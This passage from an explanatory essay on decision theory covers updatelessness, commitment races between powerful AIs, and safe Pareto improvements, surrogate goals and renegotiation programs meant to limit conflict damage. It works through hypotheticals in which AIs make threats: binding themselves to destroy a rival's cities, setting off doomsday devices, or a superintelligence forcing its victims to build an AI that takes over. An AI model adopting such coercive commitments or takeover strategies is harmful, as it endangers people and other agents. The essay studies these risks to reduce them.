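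If the agent thinks there is a probability p that the predictor is crazy, never swerving is worth −10p. Being willing to swerve is worth −1, because both kinds of predictor will then go straight. The agent should be willing to swerve only if p is above 10%.

Now suppose the agent has never thought of crazy predictors. It plans never to swerve, expecting the predictor to give way, and then sees the predictor go straight. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility, sticks to its plan and crashes. An open-minded agent works out what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had it thought of them, and follows the plan that would have been best given that probability. It swerves if the probability is 30% and goes straight if it is 5%. An ordinary agent would swerve in either case, because the predictor is already going straight and losing 1 is better than losing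 10.

An open-minded agent can be exploited. An ordinary predictor can foresee that going straight will make the agent think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it goes straight, and the agent gets −1 where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. The agent could protect itself by keeping its old plan whenever a change would let someone profit in this way, but then it would crash into every predictor that really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no version of the rule can always follow the best plan according to its revised prior and also always be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer the version that can be exploited.

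In a footnote, *Open-minded updatelessness* counts as "crazy" any predictor that goes straight by mistake or because it mispredicted the agent. The post also suggests a more plausible case, in which the other side has committed to an idea of fairness that the agent never considered. Alice's victim in the earlier example had the same problem with threateners who ignored his policy, and an agent that had never imagined such people would not have allowed for them.

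The approach also depends on how the agent sets its new prior. Splitting the probability evenly between ordinary and crazy predictors would put p at 50%, far above the threshold. The agent could instead keep the relative odds of the old possibilities unchanged when it adds the new one, but philosophers have found cases where learning of a new possibility should change the old odds. The name "open-minded" comes from a similar proposal in statistics. Sterkenburg and de Heide show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that this proposal loses the guarantee that standard Bayesian learners eventually converge on the true hypothesis. They offer a repaired version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

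An open-minded agent might also decide to close its mind. Macé and colleagues give three possible reasons: staying open may take more computation, the agent may fear being led to beliefs or values it now rejects, or others may find a closed policy easier to simulate and so take it more seriously. The third is a reason to close it early. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short definition that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on evidence, but does not specify which changes to allow.

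### When the agent's standards change

An agent may also discover a better way of bargaining after committing. Suppose that Alice and Bob are splitting $10 in an ultimatum game, with Bob making the offer. Alice worries that the deal will fall through, so she binds herself to accept anything above 20%. She then learns of Yudkowsky's rule of sometimes refusing low offers, which she would have preferred had she known about it earlier. If Bob can see her commitment, he will offer her a few cents more than $2. Under Yudkowsky's rule, his best offer would have been $5, so committing early costs her nearly $3. An open-minded Alice could switch to the new rule, but Bob might then doubt her next commitment.

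Philosophical reflection, like a new hypothesis, can make an old plan look bad. One of the original proposal's authors wrote in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that they also meant the proposal to cover reflection on how to choose a prior. A broader version would let the agent revise its plan in light of any improvement that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse.

This version can also fail if the AI defines wisdom by its current views. An AI might promise to do whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the start. To make the promise precise, it defines "maximally wise" as having its current hypotheses, its current principles for setting priors, and its current picture of what exists. Years later it concludes that Bayesian reasoning is mistaken and stops thinking in terms of priors. The promise still obliges it to act as a Bayesian, even though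 the AI meant to leave room for growing wiser.

A looser definition is hard to write because it would have to let the AI change its mind in response to genuine philosophical progress, but not because of a clever adversary or drift. Nobody has a test that reliably tells these apart. The AI's success at ordinary tasks would not show the difference, because such tasks seldom depend on whether Bayesian reasoning is correct.

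### A single promise and a rule for everything

The hitchhiker could get a lift by making one binding promise. It knows what the driver is offering and that keeping its word will cost at most $1,000. In Nesov's example, an agent that heard about Omega before the coin toss could make a similar commitment by agreeing with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay Omega the $100.

An agent that adopts an updateless rule accepts every promise of this sort at once, including those it has never considered, and its prior determines which promises those are. The rule covers offers that come without warning, as Omega's did, but a single error in the prior, such as the 5% that should have been 0.5%, affects every choice that depends on it. Arguments for keeping a particular promise therefore don't automatically support the rule, and evidence that updateless agents can be trapped doesn't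 show that the hitchhiker should refuse to pay.

*Open-minded updatelessness* notes in a footnote that an agent can plan updatelessly without believing that updateless decision theory is the correct account of rational choice. The agent could plan this way for a few well-understood kinds of bargain and update as usual everywhere else. This policy would have saved the agent in Lizard World, but it would not help with an unfamiliar offer that arrived without warning.

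A promise can include an expiry date or conditions under which it lapses. These limit the damage if the promise turns out to be unwise, but adversaries can try to exploit them, just as the ordinary predictor immediately set out to make the open-minded agent reconsider.

A single irrevocable promise can still be catastrophic if the stakes are high enough, as when an AI binds itself to destroy a rival's cities unless its demands are met. The AI doesn't need to be updateless to do this, since a CDT agent that expects others to respond to its commitments has the same reason to make them, and to make them first.

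## What happens when several powerful agents race to commit?

In the game of Chicken, a driver can win by pulling off the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window. Once the other driver sees this, they must swerve or crash. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot give way can often force the other side to do so. But if both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve.

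Daniel Kokotajlo described the same danger for AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their options and do not care how those options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless doing so would hurt their reputation too much. Among such agents, whoever commits first largely controls what the others do. Each agent therefore wants to commit early, when it still knows little about the others, although they would all do better if everyone took longer to learn and think.

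Parfit's 1984 story shows how such a race can end. Two people share a desert island, and one becomes someone who always carries out his threats. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The victim escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and the bomber can see this. Each change was sensible when it was made. Then the bomber briefly forgets that the victim ignores threats, and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut. The victim ignores him, so the bomber carries out the threat and both die.

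### Dividing 100 units

Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of a resource. If neither commits beforehand, they split it evenly. If only one commits to demanding 60, the other accepts 40, because 40 is better than nothing. If both commit to demanding 60, they fight and destroy everything, so each gets 0.

If the rival commits with probability q, committing is worth (1 − q) × 60, and holding back is worth (1 − q) × 50 + q × 40, or 50 − 10q. Committing is worth more whenever q is below 20%. For example, an AI that thinks its rival has a 10% chance of committing expects 54 from committing and 49 from holding back.

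If neither AI can see the other's choice and both behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to commit 20% of the time. Both then commit 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and each gets 48 on average instead of 50. An outcome where one always commits and the other never does is also stable, but two AIs that have not communicated have no way to agree on which one gets the 60.

A 4% chance of losing everything is serious if the resource is a civilisation's future. The real chance could be much higher, because the calculation assumes that each AI has correctly estimated how likely the other is to commit. If each instead puts the probability at 10%, both commit and they certainly fight. An AI that has never met its rival has to base this estimate on its prior, which may be wrong.

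Larger demands make the race more dangerous. If the AIs can commit to demanding 80 instead of 60, committing is worthwhile whenever q, the chance that the other AI commits, is below 60%. In the stable outcome where both behave alike, both commit 36% of the time, and each gets 32 on average. A more destructive fight makes committing less attractive. If each side loses 100 units in a fight instead of getting nothing, committing to 60 is worthwhile only when q is below about 7%, and both commit less than 0.5% of the time. The average loss also shrinks, but only if both sides have judged the risk correctly.

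Two exact copies that followed EDT or FDT would not race. Each would reason that if it commits, its copy will too, and both will get nothing. The choices of AIs from different developers would be much less closely linked, and an AI that expects its rival to choose independently would again have a reason to commit first.

### Locking in a demand

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how two AIs could make incompatible commitments. Each can build a successor that is certain to demand 60% of a contested resource. Because it takes time for either AI to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they learn that the other has too.

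DiGiovanni explains why an AI might refuse to promise that it will back down if it discovers that its rival has locked in an incompatible demand. A rival that knows about the promise can safely lock in a high demand, because the AI will give way. The rival would then have no reason to demand 60 units rather than 90.

The promise also recreates the original race. Suppose two AIs settle on 50 each if both have promised to back down. If only one has promised, it gets 40 and the other gets 60. If neither has, they fight and get nothing. These are the payoffs from the first example, except that promising to back down replaces holding back. Refusing to promise therefore gives an AI a higher expected payoff whenever its rival has less than a 20% chance of refusing too.

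More elaborate conditions might help, but an AI needs time to work out which exceptions to include. In the discussion of his post, Kokotajlo warned that while the AI is thinking, it might realise that some rivals will threaten it whatever it does. It might then make an exception for those rivals, which amounts to giving in.

People are partly protected from commitment races because they can rarely bind themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Her parents could safely ignore this, but an AI that can alter its own code might be able to carry out a similar threat. Other agents might also find it harder to retaliate against an AI. Reputation may restrain an AI less than it restrains people if the AI doesn't expect to meet many powerful agents that would punish it for showing weakness.

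When agents can read each other's code, aggressive commitments become more credible and so more attractive. Macé and colleagues point this out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, but add that the agents might also be able to verify commitments to cooperate.

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post thought that an agent that could truly bind itself would be far more reluctant to do so than a person, because it would give up the chance to respond to anything it learned later. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent has to balance the risk of making a foolish early commitment against the risk of not having a useful one. He worries that competition pushes each agent to commit earlier than would be best for all of them.

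### When learning about a rival does harm

According to Kokotajlo, the outcome of a commitment race depends on which commitments each agent has learned about by the time it chooses, not on which agent acts first in time. Two AIs in distant galaxies could therefore race without exchanging a signal, if each could work out how the other reasons.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, which they credit to Slepnev, in which being able to predict an opponent is a handicap. A person and an updateless AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The AI can simulate the person perfectly. The person knows this and writes 9, expecting the AI to foresee it. The AI does, and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. If the person had known that the AI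 could not predict them, writing 9 would have been a reckless gamble.

In a commitment race, an agent can lose in the same way just by thinking about its rival. Suppose an AI is deciding how much of the 100 units to demand. It models its rival, concludes that the rival has committed to 60, and settles for 40. But the rival committed to 60 because it had modelled the AI and foreseen that the AI would work this out and give way. If the AI had been certain to demand 50 without considering its rival, the rival would have had no reason to commit to 60. The driver in Chicken who committed after three seconds of reflection was trying to avoid this trap.

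Wei Dai described a related problem in 2011, calling it "unintentional simulation", and later reposted the message in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In his example, two updateless agents play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The first must decide within $10^{100}$ steps of computation, and the second has vastly more time. While the second agent works out the consequences of each move, it is likely to end up simulating the first and learning its choice. It then treats that choice as settled and defects, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the first agent chose.

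The extra time can leave both agents worse off. With the payoffs from the earlier dilemma, the slower agent gets $1,001,000 by defecting if the faster one cooperates. But if the faster agent foresees that the slower one will simulate it and defect, it will defect too, and each will get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. The slower agent would have done better to stop thinking while the two choices were still linked.

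Dai also adapted Newcomb's problem to show how an agent can lose by thinking too long. The predictor simulates the agent for $10^{100}$ steps and forecasts one-boxing only if the simulation has chosen one box by then. The real agent has $10^{200}$ steps to decide. If it uses them all, the predictor will have left the opaque box empty, even if the agent ends up taking only that box.

Dai's proposed solution was to let an agent choose how long to think as well as what to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent could turn itself into a program that cooperates only if the other agent has turned itself into the same program by a deadline. Dai was not very happy with the idea when reposting it. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists commitment races among the problems that research on updateless decision theory had uncovered but not solved.

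An agent could try to avoid the problem by not looking at its rivals. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold. The other driver would then gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, because the blindfolded driver wouldn't know about it. If both wore blindfolds, neither would have a reason to throw out the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is a kind of commitment, because it binds the driver to act on whatever they already believe. Two blindfolded drivers who each expect the other to swerve will still crash.

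An AI that refuses to simulate its rival cannot stop the rival from simulating it. A very capable AI may also struggle to avoid modelling other agents, because it could predict much of what a particular rival would do from general knowledge of which kinds of agents exist and how they reason.

### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to a committed opponent. Under his rule for the ultimatum game, an agent accepts unfair offers just rarely enough that the proposer expects to get less from them than from a fair offer. The same rule applies when two agents divide 100 units. An agent that thinks 50 is a fair share accepts a demand for d units, where d is more than 50, with a probability just below 50/d, so it accepts a demand for 60 just under five times in six.

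| Rival's demand | Chance that the agent accepts | Rival's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | just under 83% | just under 50 | about 33 |
| 80 | just under 63% | just under 50 | about 12 |
| 90 | just under 56% | just under 50 | about 6 |

If an agent follows this rule and has not committed to a demand of its own, its rival would do slightly better by not committing. This removes the reason to race, since committing is no longer advantageous for any value of q. The rule also doesn't depend on who committed first, so the agent has no reason to avoid learning about its rival.

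If the rival commits anyway, an agent that follows the rule gets about 33 on average, when it could have had 40 by giving in. But an agent that refused every unfair demand would get nothing, and would destroy the whole resource every time instead of one time in six.

The rule requires fewer refusals when a fight would be more destructive. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver who swerves alone scores −1 and each driver in a crash scores −10. If a fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, each driver averages −0.5. A driver facing a rival committed to going straight then has to refuse to swerve only slightly more than 5% of the time, because the rival will average just below 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5. If a crash scored −1,000,000, refusing slightly more than once in two million times would be enough.

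But the agent has to know how much its rival would lose from a refusal. If the rival could keep 30 of the 100 units even after a fight, and the agent refused a demand of 60 one time in six, the rival would average 55 and still gain from making the demand. To deter it, the agent would have to refuse slightly more than a third of the time. An agent that overestimates its rival's losses will refuse too rarely to deter unfair demands, and one that underestimates them will fight more often than necessary.

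A harder problem is that the two sides may disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two standard ways of dividing gains in economics. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units, and one values them all equally while the other has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 67 and 33, which is two thirds of the most each could hope for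 (100 and 50). The first AI can think 67 is its fair share while the second thinks it is being cheated.

If the second AI followed Yudkowsky's rule, it would accept the demand for 67 just under 75% of the time. This is much better than certain war, but two AIs that were both trying to be fair would still lose everything about one time in four. They might do better if many dealings led them to agree on what is fair, or if each offered a little more than it thought it owed. Neither change would help in a single meeting where each had already committed to an exact split.

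The rival can also apply this rule to the agent. If it thinks it deserves 60 and the agent deserves 40, it will see a demand for 50 as unfair and accept it just under 80% of the time. Each side then gives the other a reason to accept its idea of fairness. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument think it assumes that the rival will adjust to the agent, when the rival may have committed because it expects the agent to adjust.

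In an example from DiGiovanni, two agents negotiate over which values to give a successor AI, and each submits a program to a central server at the same time. One program demands an equal share no matter what. The other demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if it is refused. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off, even though most people would consider the first agent's demand reasonable.

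### Would very capable agents avoid the race?

Yudkowsky doubts that two superintelligent agents would let whichever committed first take $9 out of $10. He is especially sceptical of arguments that the agent with less computing power would win. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to bargain in a way that gives neither a reason to outmanoeuvre the other.

Kokotajlo agrees that truly rational agents would probably handle these cases well. He is less confident about the AIs people will actually build. Designers who asked experts for a theory of rationality would probably get CDT, EDT or standard game theory, all of which can produce bullies and cowards. An AI might also pick up such reasoning early on, because it works well in many ordinary situations, and be caught in a race before it could adopt anything better. An AI foolish enough to commit hastily might be too foolish to be dangerous,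 but Kokotajlo doesn't think we should count on that.

Adopting an updateless decision theory does not solve the problem either. Demski, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), concludes that it doesn't provide the concepts that several agents need to coordinate. Demski thinks two proposed approaches won't work without further breakthroughs: choosing a policy that rewards others for cooperating, and treating one's own cooperation as evidence that similar agents will cooperate. Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), suspects that updateless agents would be worse at coordinating, and is not convinced that superintelligences could easily avoid commitment races. Whether they could may depend on their early beliefs. For example, a young superintelligence that thought most others were simulating it and adapting to it would want to be stubborn.

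*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) have no reason to rush. An agent can take a long time to choose its commitment, as long as it finishes before looking at anyone else's and doesn't think for so long that simulating it would take more compute than others can spare. Each side knows that the other is also choosing without looking, so both have a reason to ask for about half.

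The post also proposes penalties that grow with the overlap between the demands. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie, and each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. Under the same rule, each agent ends up three points below half for every point above half that both demand. Two agents that each demanded 60% would keep 20% each instead of nothing, but two that each demanded two thirds would destroy the whole pie.

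The day after publishing the post, its author gave this solution a 75% chance of working, worrying that an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. Some rivals may be like a rock with an ultimatum written on it, because nothing will change their demand. Refusing a rock gains nothing, so an agent might make an exception and yield to any rival that turned itself into a rock before it knew about the exception. If agents do this, the race may start again, because becoming a rock without knowing about the exception is a winning move, even though it seems that an exception can't encourage agents that don't know about it.

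A commenter on the post replied that refusing a rock's demands punishes the agent that chose to become one. If unfair agents often became rocks, other agents would learn to suspect every rock and refuse its demands. The post's author thought this might be a better argument than the original, but was no longer certain that commitment races end fairly. That leaves the narrower claim that the proposal's penalties could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

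Commitment races might matter little if one side is much stronger. An agent can force concessions only up to the harm it can threaten, and a far stronger agent can take what it wants. Kokotajlo accepts that a single AI might become so powerful on Earth that bargaining with others would hardly matter, but he thinks it might still face rivals elsewhere in the universe if acausal bargaining is possible.

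He has also become fairly optimistic about the outcome. If AIs were as good at dealing with one another as people are, he would expect them to squabble, fight occasionally and eventually set up a stable government. Most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. He also thinks real agents are unlikely to start out as pure bullies and cowards. They will probably have habits and ideas of fairness that make them hard to exploit. An agent that expects to meet many such opponents has less reason to make aggressive commitments. He still considers the risk unacceptably high and counts the problem among his top priorities.

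Wei Dai is less optimistic, having worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Dai suspects there may be no neat solution, and agents may have to make the best commitments they can as quickly as they can, with some trading and cooperation. People have a poor record of resisting threats, and an AI that learned from them or deferred to them might be no better. The losers could also suffer much more than people do under exploitation today. A human exploiter has to keep the victims alive to work and avoid provoking a rebellion, but a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI that shares its goals and let that AI take over.

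## What could limit the damage when commitments clash?

When two AIs lock in incompatible demands, the worst losses come from the fight that follows. Agents that cannot rule out a clash might still agree beforehand to make it less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. The agents make the same demands and concessions as before, but failing to agree harms them less.

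*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which chooses whether to demand the desert or yield it and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so both commissions raise armies whatever they decide about the desert. If both demand it, the countries fight a devastating war.

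Suppose each parliament instead tells its commission to raise no army, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would be invaded. The countries' payoffs are then:

| What the commissions do | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
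| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands, the other yields | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both yield | 1 each | 1 each |

The commissions still act as though a clash were worth −3, so they should demand and yield just as often as before. If each demands the desert a quarter of the time, which is the stable outcome when both behave alike, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Neither parliament has to know these figures, because the new instructions are at least as good for both countries in every row. This matters in games like Chicken, where a driver who expects the other to swerve would refuse to settle by a coin toss but would lose nothing by agreeing to make a crash less harmful.

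The pretence is necessary because, if the commissions acted on the true value of a clash, both would always demand the desert. Demanding would be worth 2 instead of 1 against a country that yields, and 1 instead of 0 against one that demands. A country that would have won the whole desert by standing firm would then get 1 instead of 2, so it would have a reason to reject the scheme.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. Both assumptions are mild, but the second can fail when people value winning partly because it is dangerous. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that drivers in Chicken may win admiration because they risked their lives, so making a crash less harmful could also make winning worth less. *Choosing What Game to Play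 without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to an outsider who must choose which of two games a pair of people will play and cannot predict how they will play either one.

### Simulated conflict and surrogate goals

Agents that fail to agree can simulate a war and honour the result without fighting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a lottery that gives a disputed territory to each side with the probability that it would have won the war. The two AIs that were dividing 100 units each committed to demanding 60 units 20% of the time. They clashed 4% of the time, got nothing when they did, and averaged 48 each. If they are equally strong and draw lots for the 100 units after a clash, each averages 50 from the clash and 50 overall. The scheme works only if the loser is bound to accept the result,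 since it will still have its weapons.

An agent with a surrogate goal has added a goal that it did not previously care about, in the hope that anyone who threatens it will threaten that goal instead. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the added goal to a honeypot. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year. That paper comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs.

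Suppose Alice can threaten to press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money and $500 of her own unless he pays her $1,000. Bob hands his finances to an AI that hates anyone painting a certain rock blue as much as it hates losing $10,000. Bob does not care about the rock, and painting it would cost Alice $400. The AI is equally likely to pay whether Alice threatens to press the button or to paint the rock.

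| | Alice threatens Bob's money | Alice threatens to paint the rock |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pays | Alice gains $1,000, Bob loses $1,000 | Alice gains $1,000, Bob loses $1,000 |
| The AI refuses and Alice follows through | Alice loses $500, Bob loses $10,000 | Alice loses $400, Bob loses nothing |

Alice should prefer to threaten the rock, because she loses $100 less if the AI refuses. Bob pays no more often than before, and a refusal no longer ruins him.

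But the $100 that attracts Alice to the rock also makes her more willing to make a threat at all. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI will pay, she would not threaten Bob's money, because that threat is worth making only if the chance is above one third. Threatening the rock is worth 0.3 × $1,000 − 0.7 × $400 = $20 to her, so she makes the threat, and Bob loses an average of $300. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) describes this drawback, explaining that a surrogate goal weakens the target's bargaining position if the threatener would rather carry out a threat against the surrogate than against the original goal.

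Bob can nearly remove this cost by choosing a surrogate that is only slightly cheaper to attack than his money, but to do that he has to know Alice's costs. If he thinks painting the rock would cost her $499 but it would really cost $550, she will threaten the money after all. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats this kind of private information as one of two main obstacles to the idea.

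### Programs that renegotiate

Agents that can read each other's code could build similar arrangements into their programs. A renegotiation program, for example, adds a routine to an ordinary bargaining program. The ordinary program makes its usual demands whether or not the rival has such a routine. If both sides have one and their demands clash, each proposes an outcome better for both. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome, and otherwise the clash goes ahead.

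In the negotiation over a successor AI's values, one program demanded an equal share, which set off a doomsday device because the other demanded 80%. DiGiovanni shows how a routine could have helped. Each program keeps its demand, but if the demands clash, both propose attempting a takeover without the device. That would still be a violent struggle, but both sides prefer it to doomsday.

DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether a self-interested agent would choose to add such a routine. They imagine two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants disagree, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. An assistant will insist on its own principal's favourite slot if it expects the other to give way, and if both do this,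 there is no meeting. A routine that turns the disagreement into a meeting in slot 3 gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

Under the paper's assumptions, adding a renegotiation routine never lowers what an agent expects to get, so agents that renegotiate whenever they expect to lose nothing by it will all do so. They might still clash by proposing different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each agent announce a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on what the other side is willing to accept, and the agents choose from the overlap. The paper shows that each agent can secure at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if no change could help one side without hurting the other. In the scheduling example, this minimum is 1 for each principal.

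The floor can be low. If two AIs dividing 100 units can only split them evenly or 60–40, each gets at least 40 after a clash. If either can demand all 100, its rival's floor is 0, which is no better than a fight that leaves both with nothing. The guarantee would still help if each side would lose 100 units in a fight. In effect, it ensures that an agent ends up no worse off than if it had surrendered completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that agents will not always have an incentive to agree to anything better than this guarantee.

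An agent can offer the floor without giving its rival a reason to provoke a clash, because the rival gets no more from the floor than from giving in. If an AI offered 50 units after every clash, a rival that would otherwise have accepted 40 would gain by provoking a clash.

### What the guarantee assumes

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the agents choose their programs simultaneously and independently. An agent that moved first could announce its program and try to influence its rival's choice. In unpublished work, DiGiovanni and others have found that the core of the argument does not seem to need this assumption, but have not yet checked this precisely.

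The paper also assumes that agents are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. An agent that adds a renegotiation routine must believe that a rival without one will treat it exactly as if it had not added the routine. The argument for this is that a rival gains nothing by being tougher on agents that renegotiate if toughness disqualifies it from the better fallback. But a rival might check only whether an agent uses SPIs at all and demand more from every agent that does, in which case that argument would not apply.

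DiGiovanni adds that the published algorithm is flawed because it offers the fallback to any program that uses the same kind of routine, even one that bargains harder as a result. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, though nobody has confirmed it formally.

Finally, each agent must be able to verify what its rival's program would have done in other circumstances. Suppose a rival demands 60 units and offers a peaceful fallback. The agent needs to know whether the rival would also have demanded 60 from an agent without a routine, or whether it raised its demand because it expected the fallback. In the model, the agent can find out by reading the rival's code, but real AI systems may be harder to read. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid the problem, since the other side would only have to verify that the AI's goal had changed and that the AI was in charge.

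### Why agents might still refuse

Agents may disagree about which SPI to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the desert example with a second unarmed option that lets one of the countries annex the desert peacefully after a clash. That country prefers the new arrangement and the other prefers the original one, so they have to bargain over how to avoid the war that failed bargaining would cause. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country could accept whichever SPI the other demands, as long as it can't be safely improved further. Every such SPI would remove the war, so even the more compliant country would be better off than before. This is good advice when war is the main danger, but the other country gets most of the remaining gains.

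The case for SPIs also has a gap, which Oesterheld has pointed out. The new instructions can be better than the default without being better than everything else a parliament could do. The parliament might prefer to order its commission, publicly and irrevocably, to demand the desert with an army. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by defining an SPI as an improvement on any programs the agents might have used, rather than only on one particular default.

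The most serious difficulty may be that agents demand more when a clash does less damage, as people may take less care of things they have insured. Suppose the two AIs from the earlier example, which can demand 60 of the 100 units, each get 40 after a clash instead of nothing. If its rival holds back, an AI gets 60 by demanding 60 and 50 by holding back. If its rival demands 60, it gets 40 either way. Neither AI has any reason to hold back, so both demand 60 every time and get 40 each. That is less than the 48 they averaged when a clash destroyed everything, even though the change would leave neither AI worse off if their demands stayed the same.

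If one of the AIs faced a rival that refused to take part, its new habit of always demanding 60 would be dangerous. If the rival still made that demand 20% of the time, the two would have a real fight 20% of the time instead of 4%.

DiGiovanni expects agents to agree to an SPI only with counterparts whose demands the SPI does not inflate, and defines this in two ways. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not take part. An agent could meet the first condition but not the second if it demanded 60% from everyone because it expected most of them to use SPIs, but would have demanded 50% had it known that this counterpart would not. The AIs that each demanded 60 every time behaved like this.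 Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary, and the stricter one would require more planning from developers.

### Commitments that others can check

To adopt the new instructions in the desert example, each parliament has to show that its commission will treat a harmless clash as a war. That may be possible if a program with readable code makes the decisions, but hardly if people make them in their heads. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) looks for SPIs that rely only on promises others could see being broken.

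In one example, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each can claim it by sending a navy or making an announcement. If both send navies, they fight and get −10 each. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 2. They agree instead to write "navy" or "announcement" on paper and reveal the papers together, after committing to a result for each combination. If both write "navy", they toss a coin to decide between war and joint control, and the toss is worth −4 to each on average. If only one writes "navy", it gets 5 and the other gets 2. If neither does, each gets 3.2.

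Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries should choose as they would have done without the papers. Because they act on their real payoffs here, they cannot make war harmless without changing the game. They can only make it less bad by shrinking the gaps between all the payoffs in the same proportion. The agreement also obliges them to go to war if the coin lands the wrong way, even though both would then rather call it off. If each expected the other to back out, writing "navy" would seem less dangerous.

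*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) proposes a way to replace the destruction with a payment. In its version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9. If only one swerves, the swerver gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The drivers write down their choices instead of acting on them. If both write "straight", they actually both swerve, which gives them 6 in total, and then together pay 24 to an outsider. Each ends up with −9, as in a crash, but nobody is hurt.

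The drivers sell an outsider the right to this payment before they choose. If each goes straight one time in six, both do so once in 36 times, and the outsider then collects 24. The right is therefore worth about 0.67, and each driver gains 0.33. The drivers do not have to estimate this probability because the buyer does. But the buyer must not be able to influence their choices, and the drivers must be able to pay. An AI that has threatened to destroy a civilisation may have nothing of comparable value to hand over.

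To see how often such improvements exist, the same paper generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common, and larger, than earlier methods did. But it also made them harder to agree on, because players can argue about how to divide the gains. Random payoffs may not resemble those in a real conflict, and the experiments do not test whether agents would accept the improvements.

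### Losing the option by accident

DiGiovanni thinks AIs will probably use SPIs without special effort by their developers, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because AIs or the people directing them could rule out SPIs by mistake. In a research agenda published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, DiGiovanni describes two ways this could happen. AIs might still be able to use an SPI but lose the incentive to agree to one, or they might become unable to use one.

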